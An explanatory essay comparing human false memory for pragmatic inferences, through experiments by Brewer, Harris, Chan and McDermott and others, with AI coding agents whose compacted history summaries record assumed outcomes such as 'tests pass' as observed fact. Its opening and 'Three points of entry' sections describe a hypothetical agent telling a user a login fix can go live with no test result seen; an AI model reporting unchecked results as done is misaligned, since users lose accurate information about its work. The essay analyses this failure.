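# Remembering inferences as observations in humans and in compacted agent histories

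## Observation, inference and the compaction of agent histories

People sometimes remember a conclusion they drew as something they saw or heard. AI agents make a similar error in written summaries of their histories. An agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a language model and executing the actions it requests. When the agent's history grows too long, a model replaces the older part with a summary, and it can write that something happened when nobody checked that it did. Psychologists have studied the human error since the 1970s, while the studies of agents date from 2025 and 2026.

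Suppose a user tells a coding agent that customers with a capital letter in their email address cannot log in. The agent opens the login function, changes one line and starts the test suite. The editing tool confirms the change. The test tool limits the length of its output, so it returns forty lines of progress messages and cuts off before the result. The agent moves on to its next task. An hour later, a model summarizes the agent's history and writes "login bug fixed, tests pass". The agent reads this and tells the user that the fix can go live.

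The agent observed that the file changed and that the tests started. The user reported that some customers could not log in. The summary entry is entirely inference, because no tool returned a test result and nobody tried to log in. Anything a tool or system returns to the agent (its environment output) counts here as observation, although one could object that a test runner's result is itself a kind of report. The passing test run is an assumed outcome, meaning a result that the agent expects from its action but that no environment output establishes.

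The entry may still be true, and perhaps all the tests passed. But it no longer shows its epistemic status, or how well established the claim is, which a user deciding whether to release the fix would want to know.

### Logical and pragmatic inference

A logical inference follows from a statement with certainty. If the agent changed line 12 of the file, then the file has changed, and accepting the first claim while denying the second is a contradiction. A pragmatic inference is weaker. In *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2021) describe it as something the reader expects although the sentence neither states nor necessarily implies it. Their test is to join the statement and the denial of the conclusion with "but not". If the result is consistent, the inference was pragmatic. Their example is the psychologist William Brewer's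 sentence about a karate champion who hit a cinder block, which many people later recall as a sentence about breaking one.

Both halves of the login entry are pragmatic inferences under this test. One can say without contradiction "The agent changed the login function but did not fix the bug" or "The agent ran the tests, but they did not pass". The test considers only what the words commit a speaker to, not how probable the conclusion is, so a pragmatic inference can be nearly certain in practice.

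Readers supply these conclusions from what they already know. Maraver and colleagues point out that the word "champion" suggests strength and skill, which make it likely that the block broke. A schema is general knowledge of what a kind of place, event or routine usually contains. Anyone who has worked with software has a schema for repairing a bug: find the fault, edit the code, run the tests, see them pass, report. Reading about four of these steps is enough to suggest the fifth.

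This happens in ordinary reading. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, people normally understand an event by building a model of the situation from world knowledge, and so risk adding information that was never there. The column then raises the question of why people do not drift into wholesale fabrication if comprehension is this constructive.

### How people judge where a memory came from

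*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the framework that most of the later work builds on, in a review that ranges from eyewitness testimony to how fiction gets into what people take for fact. Source monitoring means judging whether a remembered item was seen, done, told, imagined or inferred. The central claim is that memories carry no reliable label of their source, so people have to work it out each time.

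Johnson and Mitchell describe the process in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*. An event has many features, such as objects, people, colours, a place, and the person's thoughts at the time. Some of these enter memory, and the person later recalls some of those. The person then decides what kind of mental experience this is by comparing its features with beliefs about what memories of different origins are usually like. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) sort the useful features into four groups: context in space and time, sensory detail, meaning and emotion, and traces of the person's own mental operations, such as reasoning. For example, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

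Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory and spatial detail, while memories of imagined or reasoned ones tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. But the distributions overlap, and Johnson and Mitchell note that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. Garrison and colleagues report two proposals for how people decide where a memory came from. In one, people weigh the memory's active features together, and in the other, they match the memory against earlier ones of known origin.

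People make most such judgments quickly and without deliberation, but they can also slow down and look for further evidence. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then rejects the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town. People tend to check in this way much more often when a mistake would have serious consequences. Errors become more common when attention is divided, when time is short, when the possible sources resemble each other, or when the person applies a lax standard.

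People also use schemas at this stage, asking themselves which source would be plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* (2020) gives the example of someone who decides that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. According to the article, this works well in typical situations but misleads in untypical ones, and it requires no memory of the original episode. A person can therefore be confident about a source based on general knowledge alone.

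On this account, the same mechanism produces correct and incorrect judgments, so an error does not mean that a separate faculty has failed. The errors also go in both directions. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* (2017) reports that people misremember actions they watched as actions they performed, and vice versa.

The framework suggests why pragmatic inferences are easy to mistake for observations. Someone who reached a conclusion after ten minutes of hard thought should remember much of that thinking, which is evidence that they didn't hear the conclusion from someone else. An inference made in passing leaves little thinking to remember. Johnson and Mitchell cite experiments from 1973 in which people heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher and often remembered hearing that he broke it. A listener who pictures the fragments produces the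 kind of sensory detail that usually marks a perceived event.

### The agent loop

An agent's raw history has one advantage over human memory, which is that it carries source labels. These labels come from the loop that produces the history. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the version of this loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and find essentially the same design in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents.

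The agent program sends the language model everything it currently holds: fixed instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of earlier tool calls. The model returns text and sometimes a structured request, such as "run this shell command". The program executes the request, appends the result to the history and calls the model again. When a reply contains no request, the program shows the reply to the user and waits. In the login example, one pass would read the function, one would change it and one would start the tests.

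*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) represents an agent's run as a sequence of actions and outputs, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …. The outputs come from the environment, while the actions and any accompanying reasoning come from the agent. The full history keeps the two kinds of text separate, so a reader can always check whether "tests pass" came from the test runner or from the model.

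A language model accepts only a limited amount of text at once. Engineers call this limit the context window and measure it in tokens (words or pieces of words). Tirmazi and colleagues add that models reason less well as their input grows, so developers often want to shorten the input well before it reaches the limit.

### Compaction step by step

Compaction replaces the agent's earlier history with a shorter text from which the agent continues. The compactor is the model that writes this text, and it may be the same model as the agent. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, uses the current session's model by default and lets users choose another, according to its documentation, *Compaction*.

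A threshold sets the process off. In Anthropic's *Compaction*, the documentation for its Claude models, the default is 150,000 tokens of input. Min and Chen then distinguish four pieces of text. *P* is the fixed prompt, which includes the task instruction and which nobody compresses. *M*ₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, empty the first time round. *H*ₜ is the stretch of history since that summary, and *R*ₜ is the most recent interaction, which stays word for word. The compactor *C* reads all four and writes a new summary:

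*M*ₜ = *C*(*P*, *M*ₜ₋₁, *H*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

The agent continues from *P*, *M*ₜ and *R*ₜ, and *H*ₜ is no longer in its input. In the login case, *H*ₜ held the edit, its confirmation and the forty lines of test output. The agent's input now contains only what the compactor wrote about them.

Whether a summary keeps observations and inferences apart depends a good deal on the compactor's instructions. Anthropic's default prompt calls for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Min and Chen reproduce OpenClaw's prompt, which requires five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending user asks, and exact identifiers such as file paths. It also tells the compactor to keep track of which user said what, but it has no instruction to separate what a tool returned from what the agent supposed. An observed result and an expected one can therefore end up as neighbouring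 bullet points in the same grammatical form.

The compactor may also see less than the agent did. OpenClaw shortens ordinary long tool results to 2,000 characters before passing them to the compactor. It marks the cut and keeps the beginning and the end, so that a result code on the last line survives. In very long histories, it shortens older results to 500 characters. Where whole messages are missing, OpenClaw tells the compactor not to guess their content. This precaution is sensible, but it is aimed at gaps that the software itself made and marked. If the result of a test run never arrived, the history has no such marker unless the test tool supplied one.

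Tirmazi and colleagues separate compaction methods that select, keeping some items of the history and dropping the rest, from methods that generate new text. A selecting method might keep the agent's remark that the change should work and drop the test output. That would be misleading, but the remark would still include the word "should". A generating method can write a claim that appears nowhere in the history, such as "tests pass". Codex and Gemini CLI rely on generated summaries, while Claude Code and OpenCode combine them with selection.

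### Why later summaries build on earlier ones

Writing each summary afresh from the complete history could avoid much of this. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, with Claude Fable 5, reading an 800,000-token history costs $8 and writing a 100,000-token summary costs $5. The writing alone takes about 26 minutes. An agent that did this at every query would be unusable, so deployed agents carry the compacted text forward and later compact it again.

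An entry in the first summary therefore becomes input to the second. When the compactor writes *M*₂, it does not have the truncated test output. It has only *M*₁, which contains "login bug fixed, tests pass", and nothing to check that against. OpenClaw's documentation directs the compactor to keep the facts of the previous summary when it leaves messages out of a long history. The same difficulty arises in defining a good entry. Min and Chen call an entry supported if an environment output or the previous summary establishes it. This is reasonable when the previous summary is the only surviving account, but it also means that an unfounded claim in one summary counts as supported in the next.

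Tirmazi and colleagues prove their results for a single compaction and argue that repeating it can only discard more information. This is true of information about the original session, but the number of claims in the text can still grow, since each new summary can contain conclusions that the previous one did not.

The evidence usually still exists. OpenClaw keeps the full conversation on disk, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for its Inspect testing software, says that compaction changes only the model's input and leaves the core history intact. An investigator can therefore go back and find the forty lines of test output, but the agent does not see them unless something prompts it to search the log or run the tests again. In some systems, even the investigator cannot read the compacted history to compare it with the log. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes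 an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward and is "not intended to be human-interpretable".

### Three points of entry

An inference can pass for an observation at three different moments, and the login example could have gone wrong at any of them.

An agent can make the inference during the event. For example, it sees the test output cut off and writes "tests pass, moving on" before any compaction takes place. The compactor then copies a claim that was already in the history, and may copy it accurately. Similarly, a human listener can picture the broken pitcher while the sentence is still being spoken.

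An inference can be recorded as an observation when the record is first written. Here the agent never said whether the tests passed. The compactor reads an edit, a test command and then work on an unrelated job, and fills in the passing result that would normally come between them. A fixed rule can have the same effect without a model. OpenClaw keeps a list of modified files alongside its summaries and leaves an edit off only if the tool explicitly reported that nothing changed, so an edit with no result stays on the list. The documentation calls this conservative, and it does make overlooking a change less likely, but the list can then include a change that no output confirmed.

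An inference can also be mistaken for an observation when the record is read. Suppose the summary contains only "changed login function, ran tests", which is accurate. An hour later, the agent reads it, assumes that whoever ran the tests saw them pass before moving on, and tells the user that they passed. People make the same mistake. Johnson and Mitchell write that related information can come to mind during an event or when remembering it, and that people attribute it to the event in either case.

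The user receives the same message in all three versions. Rerunning the tests would have prevented it in the first, comparing the summary with the tool outputs in the second, and reading the accurate summary more carefully in the third. With an agent, the stored log usually shows which version occurred. Experimenters who work with people have no such log. They know which sentence they presented and which one the person gave back, but they have to reconstruct where the extra information came in from the instructions, the delays and the form of the test.

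## Brewer's sentence experiment and memory for testimony

The earliest experiments of this kind asked people to recognize sentences, which is easier than reproducing them. Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972), in *Sentence memory*, found that people have trouble telling a sentence they heard from a new one when both describe the same scene. Someone who has heard that three turtles rested on a log and a fish swam beneath them will often think they heard that the fish swam beneath the log. If the turtles sat beside the log, the same change of wording describes a different scene, and people notice it more easily. The unstated fact comes close to a logical inference, since whatever is beneath the turtles is also beneath the log they sit on. The finding may not be very robust. Rachev repeated the experiment in Bulgarian in 2025 and did not find this difference in recognition scores, although FORRT,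 which keeps a public record of replications, classes the attempt as uninformative.

In 1973, Johnson, Bransford and Solomon tested inferences about consequences rather than arrangements, in the work that included the broken pitcher. In another story, a boy hits a baseball and watches it fly into the picture window of a house. Listeners later tended to accept that they had heard a sentence about the ball breaking the window, though the story doesn't guarantee that the window broke. But the experimenters had written that sentence, so the listeners only had to agree that they had heard it.

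### Brewer's procedure and scoring

In William Brewer's 1977 experiment, people heard sentences that stop just short of an obvious outcome, such as a safe-cracker putting a match to a fuse or a hungry python catching a mouse. Later they received a cue for each sentence and tried to produce it from memory. Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for running experiments, distributes a classroom version of the task with Brewer's own summary of the results. Participants recalled 19% of the items correctly, while 26% of the responses were the implication instead, such as "the safe-cracker lit the fuse". The gap was much wider for some sentences. For example, people were far more likely to recall that the python ate the mouse than that it caught it.

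Participants seem to have recalled the unstated outcome more often than the sentence. I would not rely on the exact difference, because the first figure is a share of items and the second is a share of responses, so a blank answer might count towards one but not the other.

Maraver and colleagues adapted Brewer's scoring rules for their experiments in Lisbon. Participants read 60 Portuguese sentences for 4.5 seconds each. After each sentence, most groups spent five seconds solving a simple sum, which made it harder to rehearse the sentence. After the last sentence, all participants spent five minutes counting differences between pictures. They then saw the sentences again in a new order, each with a gap to fill, as in "The karate champion ____ the cinder block".

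Scorers sorted the answers into four kinds. "Hit", or any synonym that keeps the meaning, is correct. "Broke" or "destroyed" is a pragmatic inference. Any other wrong answer, such as "lifted" or "moved", is an intrusion, and an empty gap is an omission.

The rule about synonyms separates implications from paraphrases. "Struck" adds nothing to the original, because it would be contradictory to say that the champion struck the block but did not hit it. "Broke" adds an event that may not have happened. An answer therefore counts as correct if it preserves the meaning, even if the person forgot the exact verb.

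This scoring method can undercount inferences. Scorers work from a list of expected inferences for each sentence, so they count an inference that nobody anticipated as an intrusion. For example, Maraver and colleagues list "kicked" as an intrusion, but a person who wrote it may well have inferred that a karate champion would hit something by kicking it.

In the first Lisbon experiment, people told to memorize the sentences gave 20% correct answers and 49% inferences. The four kinds of answer should cover every gap, but the published averages for this group add up to only 78%. The averages in the second experiment do add up, apart from rounding. The comparable group in that experiment gave 29% correct answers, 48% inferences and 14% intrusions, and left 8% of the gaps empty.

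The rate of false recall depends heavily on the sentences used, so the difference between Brewer's 26% and Lisbon's 48% does not show that Portuguese students infer more. In *Can we learn from errors?*, Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2022) picked the 30 sentences that had produced the most false recall, and participants in a new test of those sentences gave inferences 54% of the time. Language also matters. *Testing pragmatic inferences* (2020) compared Portuguese and American results sentence by sentence and found no significant correlation for either correct answers or inferences, so a sentence that misleads most Americans may mislead few Portuguese readers. These experiments show that the error is common with suitable material, but not how often people turn inferences into memories in general.

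### The testimony experiment

A mistake about a cinder block has no consequences, so participants in a memory experiment have little reason to be careful about it. In 1975, Richard Harris and two colleagues used a setting where people ought to be careful. Their participants listened to an excerpt of mock courtroom testimony and later judged statements about it.

Half of the participants heard a given piece of information as an assertion, such as "I rang the burglar alarm". The other half heard only a sentence that suggested it, such as "I ran up to the burglar alarm". Everyone then rated the statement that the witness rang the alarm as true, false or indeterminate. "Indeterminate" was the right answer for people who had heard the second version, because a witness can run up to an alarm without ringing it, just as an agent can run tests that fail.

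The experiment also varied the instructions and the timing of the ratings. Half of the participants first heard a specific warning against treating implied information as asserted fact, and half did not. Half gave their ratings immediately, and half gave them two days later. Comparing immediate and delayed ratings is useful because people who answer immediately have had little time to forget the wording, so their errors are more likely to come from how they understood the testimony.

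Participants generally remembered implications as well as assertions as definite fact, and they did so even after the warning.

An answer of "true" may reflect a judgment about the world and not a memory error. A juror might remember that the witness only mentioned running up to the alarm, but think it obvious that someone who does that goes on to ring it, and so mark the statement as true. This is a reasonable explanation for the answers of people who received no warning, but it fits less well for those who were told not to draw this kind of conclusion. Either way, it would be a problem for a court, because the juror treats as established something that no witness claimed.

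The source-monitoring framework suggests one reason why a warning would do so little. Listeners who get a general warning know that some claims will be merely implied, but not which ones. To act on the warning, they have to notice each inference as they make it, and inferences made in passing are hard to notice. They may have followed the instructions whenever they noticed an inference, but noticed few of them.

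### Instructions and corrections that change the error rate

Later experiments tested other instructions, and some worked better, but telling people to memorize the sentences did not. In the first experiment by Maraver and colleagues, people who tried to memorize the sentences gave 49% inferences and people who just paid attention gave 46%, which was not a significant difference.

A third group imagined what each sentence described. One might expect this to backfire, since a person who pictures the broken block should find it harder to tell the picture from the text. In fact, this group gave only 36% inferences and 41% correct answers. But they also had five free seconds after each sentence while the others did sums, so the second experiment separated the two factors:

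| Instruction | After each sentence | Correct | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine | Free time | 46% | 38% |
| Imagine | Sums | 34% | 44% |
| Memorize | Free time | 32% | 45% |
| Memorize | Sums | 29% | 48% |

Imagining still helped when the task included sums, but it lowered inferences by only four percentage points. The reduction was statistically significant in both experiments, but a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, supported it only in the first. Maraver and colleagues suggest that forming an image makes people consider what the sentence contains, such as why it has "hit" and not "broke", and gives them more distinctive details to check later. This explanation is plausible, but the gain in correct answers is better established than the drop in inferences.

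Correcting specific errors is another approach. Maraver and colleagues (2022) had 120 students memorize 30 sentences. Half of the students then took a fill-in test, while the rest read what they believed to be another person's answers. Half of those answers were wrong, such as "The baby cried all night" for a sentence in which the baby stayed awake all night. In each group, some students saw the original sentence after every item and some did not. On a final test, these corrections helped more if students had tried to recall the sentences themselves than if they had only read the answers. In a second experiment, corrections also helped more if students had judged sentences as correct or incorrect than if they had only read those judgments.

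Unlike the courtroom warning, these corrections identified the specific sentence and gave the right wording. They were possible only because someone had kept the original, which is easy in a laboratory but often impossible for a witness.

Experiments on leading questions indicate that listeners' trust in the speaker also affects how much of a question gets into memory. In everyday conversation, people may have no reason to doubt the assumptions in a question, but witnesses often do, because the questioner may not know the facts and may want to mislead them. A warning might therefore work better if it gives people a reason to distrust a particular source than if it describes a general hazard of language.

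### Whether people report the gist on purpose

Perhaps many of these people remembered the sentence correctly. A participant might recall that the champion "hit" the block, assume the experimenter wants the meaning, and write "broke" because it conveys what the sentence implied. Outside laboratories, people rarely need the exact words of a sentence, and students may even get into trouble for repeating a textbook word for word. A fill-in test might simply measure this sensible habit of reporting the gist.

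The scoring partly answers this objection, because someone who wants to convey only the meaning can write "struck" and get full marks. Participants make an error only if they go beyond the meaning and report an outcome. The instructions also weaken the objection, at least in the 2022 study, which asked students to fill the gap with the information they had been shown. Still, a participant who writes "broke" could sincerely regard the broken block as part of what the sentence communicated.

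Confidence ratings can help show whether people know that they are supplying an outcome the sentence left out. If they do know, they should feel less sure of those answers as memories. Brewer, Sampaio and Barlow (2005) collected such ratings in two experiments on sentence recall. Confidence was a good guide to accuracy for ordinary sentences, but a much weaker one for sentences designed to invite an inference. Their explanation is that people believe a complete recall to be an accurate one. Someone who comes up with "The karate champion broke the cinder block" has a complete sentence, and so has no obvious reason to doubt it.

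Confidence can be even more misleading in recognition than in recall. In *Processes leading to confidence and accuracy in sentence recognition*, Brewer and Sampaio (2006) used sentences in which a synonym could replace the original word, and found that high confidence went with low accuracy. This shows that people can be sure of wording they never saw, but because the experiment tested only paraphrases, it doesn't show that they are equally sure of invented outcomes. In the recall experiment, the weaker relationship between confidence and accuracy may arise partly because some participants deliberately reported the gist and rated their confidence in that.

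In *Remembering pragmatic inferences*, Chan and McDermott describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people heard that a flimsy shelf weakened under the weight of the books. Given a forced choice between "weakened" and "broke", people often said they had heard "broke". Participants who remembered "weakened" had no reason to choose "broke", because the question offered both words and asked which one they had heard.

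McDermott and Chan's *Effects of repetition on memory for pragmatic inferences* found that hearing the sentences repeatedly made younger adults less likely to falsely recognize the inferences, and older adults more likely. This is hard to explain if everyone knows the wording and chooses to report the gist, because repetition should make the wording better known. McDermott and Chan explain the result by proposing that recollecting the actual sentence can expose the error, while a feeling of familiarity can encourage it. In a cued-recall test with younger adults, the effect of repetition similarly depended on how much time they had to answer.

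The 2022 corrections support the same conclusion. Students who read another person's answers also saw the original sentences, and could work out from them that "cried" was a mistake. If the errors had come only from a misunderstanding about whether wording mattered, the corrections should have helped these students as much as the students who had recalled the sentences themselves. They helped less, although recall practice itself improves memory and may explain part of the difference.

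Deliberate gist reporting therefore probably explains some of the errors in recall experiments, but not the errors in general. Guessing is harder to rule out. Someone who had never read the sentence, or who had read it and forgotten the verb, might well complete "The karate champion ____ the cinder block" with "broke". A forced choice doesn't solve this, since a person who remembers neither word can still pick the likelier one. Giving the same gaps to people who never saw the sentences would show how often the cue alone produces the inference. To find out whether participants feel that they remember the word, an experimenter has to ask them, as Chan and McDermott later did.

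### When the inference arises

Even a listener who sincerely but falsely remembers hearing an inference may have drawn it either while hearing the sentence or only during the test. *Causal inference*, a review of research on how people infer causes from language, points out that cued recall cannot distinguish these two cases.

Spiro, Esposito and Vondruska saw the same difficulty in the 1970s, and it applies even to conclusions that a text states outright. People who remember such a conclusion may have stored it or may have generated it when asked. Spiro and Esposito (1977), in *Superficial Processing of Explicit Inferences in Text*, proposed that readers take such statements for granted and never store them in a lasting form. A reader who can easily infer from the champion's blow that the block broke has little need to remember being told so. On this view, the same reconstruction can produce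 a correct memory or a false one, depending only on whether the text stated the outcome.

In *Encoding-retrieval interactions in memory for implicational sentences*, Till found some evidence that people can draw the inference before the memory test. Participants tried either to understand a list of sentences or to memorize them, and later recalled them either freely or with the implications as cues. People who had listened for understanding did better with the cues than without them, and better than memorizers who received the same cues. If the cues helped only by letting people reason backwards from the implication during the test, they should have helped the memorizers just as much. More likely, people listening for understanding had already drawn the inference and stored it with the sentence. That doesn't show that they mistook it for something they had heard, since the cue can also help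 people who know they inferred the conclusion themselves.

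## Chan and McDermott on the experience of false memory

A listener who claims to have heard "broke" when the speaker said "weakened" may be guessing, or may have a distinct sense of having heard the word. The test answer is the same in both cases, so Chan and McDermott had people report whether such answers came from remembering, knowing or guessing.

### What people report about the memory

"Remember" means that the person can recall something about encountering the item, such as the speaker's voice or a thought they had at the time. "Know" means that they recognize the item without recalling any such detail, much as one can recognize a face without knowing where one saw it. "Guess" is for answers based on neither. Some researchers reserve "know" for items that people feel certain about, while others describe it as a strong feeling of familiarity, so two experiments can get different proportions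 of each response from people with similar memories.

These judgments can help separate guesses and deliberate gist reports from sincere memories of hearing "broke". Confidence ratings don't fully separate them, because a person can be very confident in a good guess.

Chan and McDermott found that people's experiences of these false memories were indistinguishable from their experiences of true ones. If people had usually picked "broke" only because it was the more likely word, they should have called those choices guesses more often than they did their correct choices. The result also suggests that people can't detect such errors by asking themselves how the memory feels.

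What they are remembering is less obvious, since nobody said "broke". Perhaps they accurately recall details from the rest of the sentence, such as the speaker's voice and the mention of a flimsy shelf, and treat those details as evidence that they heard "broke". The remember judgment would then be based on a real memory of hearing the sentence, but mistaken about that word.

Chan and McDermott interpret their result with a model that John Wixted and Vincent Stretch proposed in 2004. In this model, each word on the test produces evidence that the person encountered it earlier, and the total combines familiarity with any recollected details. People say "remember" if the total passes a high threshold and "know" if it passes only a lower one. The model has no separate check on whether the evidence is genuine. In a choice between two words, a person picks "broke" only when the evidence for it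 seems stronger than the evidence for "weakened". The errors are therefore cases in which misleading evidence was strong, and it would not be surprising if they felt like true memories. Comparing these errors with true memories leaves out the inferences that people considered and rejected, which may well have felt different.

### Why repetition helps some people and misleads others

In *Effects of repetition on memory for pragmatic inferences*, McDermott and Chan explain the opposite effects of repetition in younger and older adults by separating familiarity from recollection. Familiarity is a quick, automatic sense of having met something before. Recollection brings back details of the occasion, and it takes more time and attention. Suppose that someone hears three times that the karate champion hit the block:

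1. Each hearing makes the scene more familiar, including the broken block if the listener thinks of it.
2. Each hearing also strengthens the memory of the word "hit".
3. On the test, "broke" feels familiar, and this feeling arrives first.
4. If the person then recollects "hit", they can reject "broke". If they don't, they have only the feeling of familiarity to go on, and it is now stronger than it would be after one hearing.

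Repetition reduces younger adults' errors because the improved memory for "hit" outweighs the inference's added familiarity. Older adults recollect less reliably. Repetition makes the inference more familiar to them, but they still don't recollect enough to reject it, so their errors increase.

Older people also tend to rely more on general knowledge when they remember sentences, which could make them more likely to remember "broke". That would explain a higher error rate overall, but not why hearing the actual sentence more often would increase it.

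Limiting the time to answer is a more direct test because it interferes with the slower process, recollection, in people of the same age. If the account is right, younger adults who must answer quickly should have the same difficulty as older adults whose recollection fails. The results from younger adults under time limits support this.

Both age groups improved when they repeated the whole procedure of study and test, so more exposure to the sentences does not in itself harm older adults. The difference is that they took a test in between. Having once answered "broke", or hesitated over it, they may know which word to listen for. The corrections that Maraver and colleagues tested in 2022 worked in a similar way, and helped more when people had first tried to recall the sentence themselves. A simpler explanation might also contribute to the improvement in the second round, since people now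 know what kind of test to expect and may adopt a stricter standard.

### Separate estimates of recollection and familiarity

McDermott and Chan infer the two processes from how error rates change. Singer and Remillard (2004), in *Retrieving text inferences*, estimated each one numerically. In their first experiment, 154 students read sentences and rated how much activity each described. Some read "The mailman delivered the letter in the rain", and others read "The letter was delivered in the rain", which only suggests a mailman. Everyone then read a separate list of words aloud and took a recognition test that included "mailman".

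Half of the students had to call a word old if it came from either the sentences or the list. The other half had to call it old only if it came from the list, and reject any word they remembered from the sentences. Let *c* be the probability of recollecting that a word came from the sentences, and *a* the probability that it feels familiar enough to accept when recollection fails. The chances of answering "old" to a word from the sentences are then:

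Either source counts: *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

Only the list counts: (1 − *c*)*a*

Recollection leads participants to answer "old" under the first instruction and "new" under the second, while familiarity leads them to answer "old" under both. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore gives *c*. Singer and Remillard used an extended version that also allows for guessing, which they estimated from words that had not appeared anywhere.

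| Test word | "Old" if either source counts | "Old" if only the list counts | Recollection (*c*) | Familiarity (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in a sentence | 57% | 15% | .34 | .15 |
| Implied by a sentence | 34% | 10% | .13 | .02 |
| Neither | 23% | 10% | – | – |

Under the first instruction, people accepted implied words only 11 percentage points more often than words with no basis in the sentences. Almost all of this difference came from recollection, and the estimate for familiarity did not differ reliably from zero. Both estimates were zero when the sentence gave no reason to infer the word, as with "poet" after a sentence about a broken television.

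This fits well with the remember judgments, but less well with the idea that inferences mislead people by feeling familiar. The form of the test may explain the conflict. People recall little of the sentence when they see only "mailman", but most of it when asked what the flimsy shelf did. Singer and Remillard's third experiment partly tested this by showing a word from the story just before each test word. Implied words then had a small but reliable familiarity of .06. But they had the same familiarity after control stories that suggested them less or not at all, so word associations are a likelier cause than the inference. All three experiments tested students, so they don't show whether familiarity has more influence on older adults.

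While reading, someone might think "mailman", a word that never appeared, and later recollect the thought without realizing that it was their own. Or they might remember the letter at the test, notice that a mailman would fit, and conclude that the sentence mentioned one. Either way, they would accept the word under one instruction and reject it under the other, so the calculation counts both as recollection. Singer and Remillard therefore say that the experiment has little bearing on when people make the inference.

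### Why imagining the sentence might help

If recollecting the exact wording protects people from false recall, anything that makes the wording more memorable should make false recall less common. This may explain why people in Maraver and colleagues' Lisbon experiments gave fewer inferences when they imagined the sentences.

The second experiment, which balanced the free time, is weak evidence for this reduction. Researchers often treat a Bayes factor above 3 as evidence for a difference. The Bayes factor for inferences was above 80,000 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second.

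Maraver and colleagues also calculated an index that compares the two main kinds of answer:

(correct − inferences) / (correct + inferences)

The score is zero when a person gives as many inferences as correct answers, and negative when they give more inferences. In the second experiment, it averaged −0.03 for people who imagined and −0.21 for people who memorized, with a Bayes factor of 12. Imagining therefore improved the balance, but people who imagined still gave about one inference for every correct answer. Most of the gain in correct answers came from people who had free time after each sentence. For those who had to do sums, the comparison between imagining and memorizing was inconclusive.

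The proposed reason is a distinctiveness heuristic, a rule of thumb people use when remembering. Someone who formed an image of each sentence expects a true memory to come with an image. If "broke" comes to mind without one, they can take that as a sign that they never read it. This depends on what they pictured, which the experimenters did not record. The heuristic would help a reader who imagined the champion's hand meeting the block, but a reader who imagined the pieces falling would have misleading evidence of having read "broke".

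There is also some evidence against the heuristic. In experiments with lists of related words, imagining reduced false recall but not false recognition. If people were rejecting words that came without an image, they should also have been able to reject them when the test showed them the word. Maraver and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that imagining may make the correct word easier to retrieve and so leave fewer gaps for a wrong one. Their second experiment gives this some support, because wrong answers that were not inferences, such as "lifted", fell too, from 14% to 10% (Bayes factor 12).

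In other research, imagining makes false memories more common, especially when people imagine actions they never performed. Maraver and colleagues suggest that imagining strengthens whatever a person imagines, whether or not it happened. In the Lisbon experiment, people imagined sentences they had actually read. The experiment didn't measure their confidence, so it can't show whether people who still wrote "broke" after forming an image were more convinced of it than the rest.

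### Whether people store the inference or rebuild it

Psychologists have disagreed about when people infer that the block broke. Some hold that people infer it while reading and store it along with what the text stated. Walter Kintsch assumed in 1974 that readers process and store an inference whether or not the text makes it explicit. Others hold that people store little more than the blow, and infer that the block broke when someone asks.

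Recall of the outcome fits both views. Spiro, Esposito and Vondruska point out in *The Representation of Derivable Information in Memory* that a failure to recall it does too, since the person may have forgotten the outcome or never stored it. To get around this, Spiro and Esposito had people read the outcome first and then changed how easy it was to work out.

Chan and McDermott's participants read a booklet of short stories about old classmates. One story had three versions, all stating that a karate champion named Steve hit a block during a demonstration and the block broke. In one version, participants read before the demonstration that Steve had fought with his wife earlier and was having trouble concentrating. In another they read this afterward, and the third version left it out.

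If readers stored that statement, it should matter little whether they learned about the quarrel before or after reading it. If they took the outcome for granted and left it to be worked out later, learning about the quarrel afterwards should make that harder, because a distracted champion might well fail. Readers who already knew about the quarrel could not take the outcome for granted, so they had a reason to store it.

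People made more errors when the quarrel came afterwards. Some said that the story never mentioned whether the block broke, and others that it said the block did not break. On a six-point scale, people who wrongly recalled that the block did not break had an average confidence of 5.06, not significantly lower than the 5.37 for correct answers. On unrelated questions about the stories, people were less sure of their errors (4.49) than of their correct answers (5.19). So they could partly detect ordinary mistakes, but not the ones they had reconstructed. This resembles what Chan and McDermott later found, and it shows that even a conclusion reconstructed during the test can seem like a good memory.

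Spiro and colleagues suggest that people may have this confidence because they are used to memory leaving out predictable information, so they don't take having to fill something in as a sign that it was never there. People may also overestimate how much they can work out later, like someone who doesn't write down an idea because it seems too obvious to forget.

Spiro and Esposito tested whether readers had stored the broken block and then corrected their memory on learning of the quarrel, as a supporter of the storage account could argue. They questioned some people straight after each story, when any correction made during reading should already have produced errors. The errors were largely absent then, and appeared only when the questions came after all the stories.

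The second experiment had only 24 participants, or six for each combination of conditions. The instructions in both experiments also asked people to read as quickly as was reasonable. In the first, they had nine minutes to read eleven stories of about 250 words each, or about 300 words a minute. Spiro and colleagues expect readers to leave more for later when time is short, so readers with more time might have stored more of the outcomes.

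Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff also doubt that readers routinely store such conclusions. According to their minimalist hypothesis, readers automatically make only the inferences that connect nearby statements or that rest on readily available knowledge. In a 1986 study, they considered a story in which an actress falls from the fourteenth storey. A reader might store only something as vague as "something bad happened", rather than "she died". The word "dead" could then come from the test, although the reader had already inferred part of its meaning from the story.

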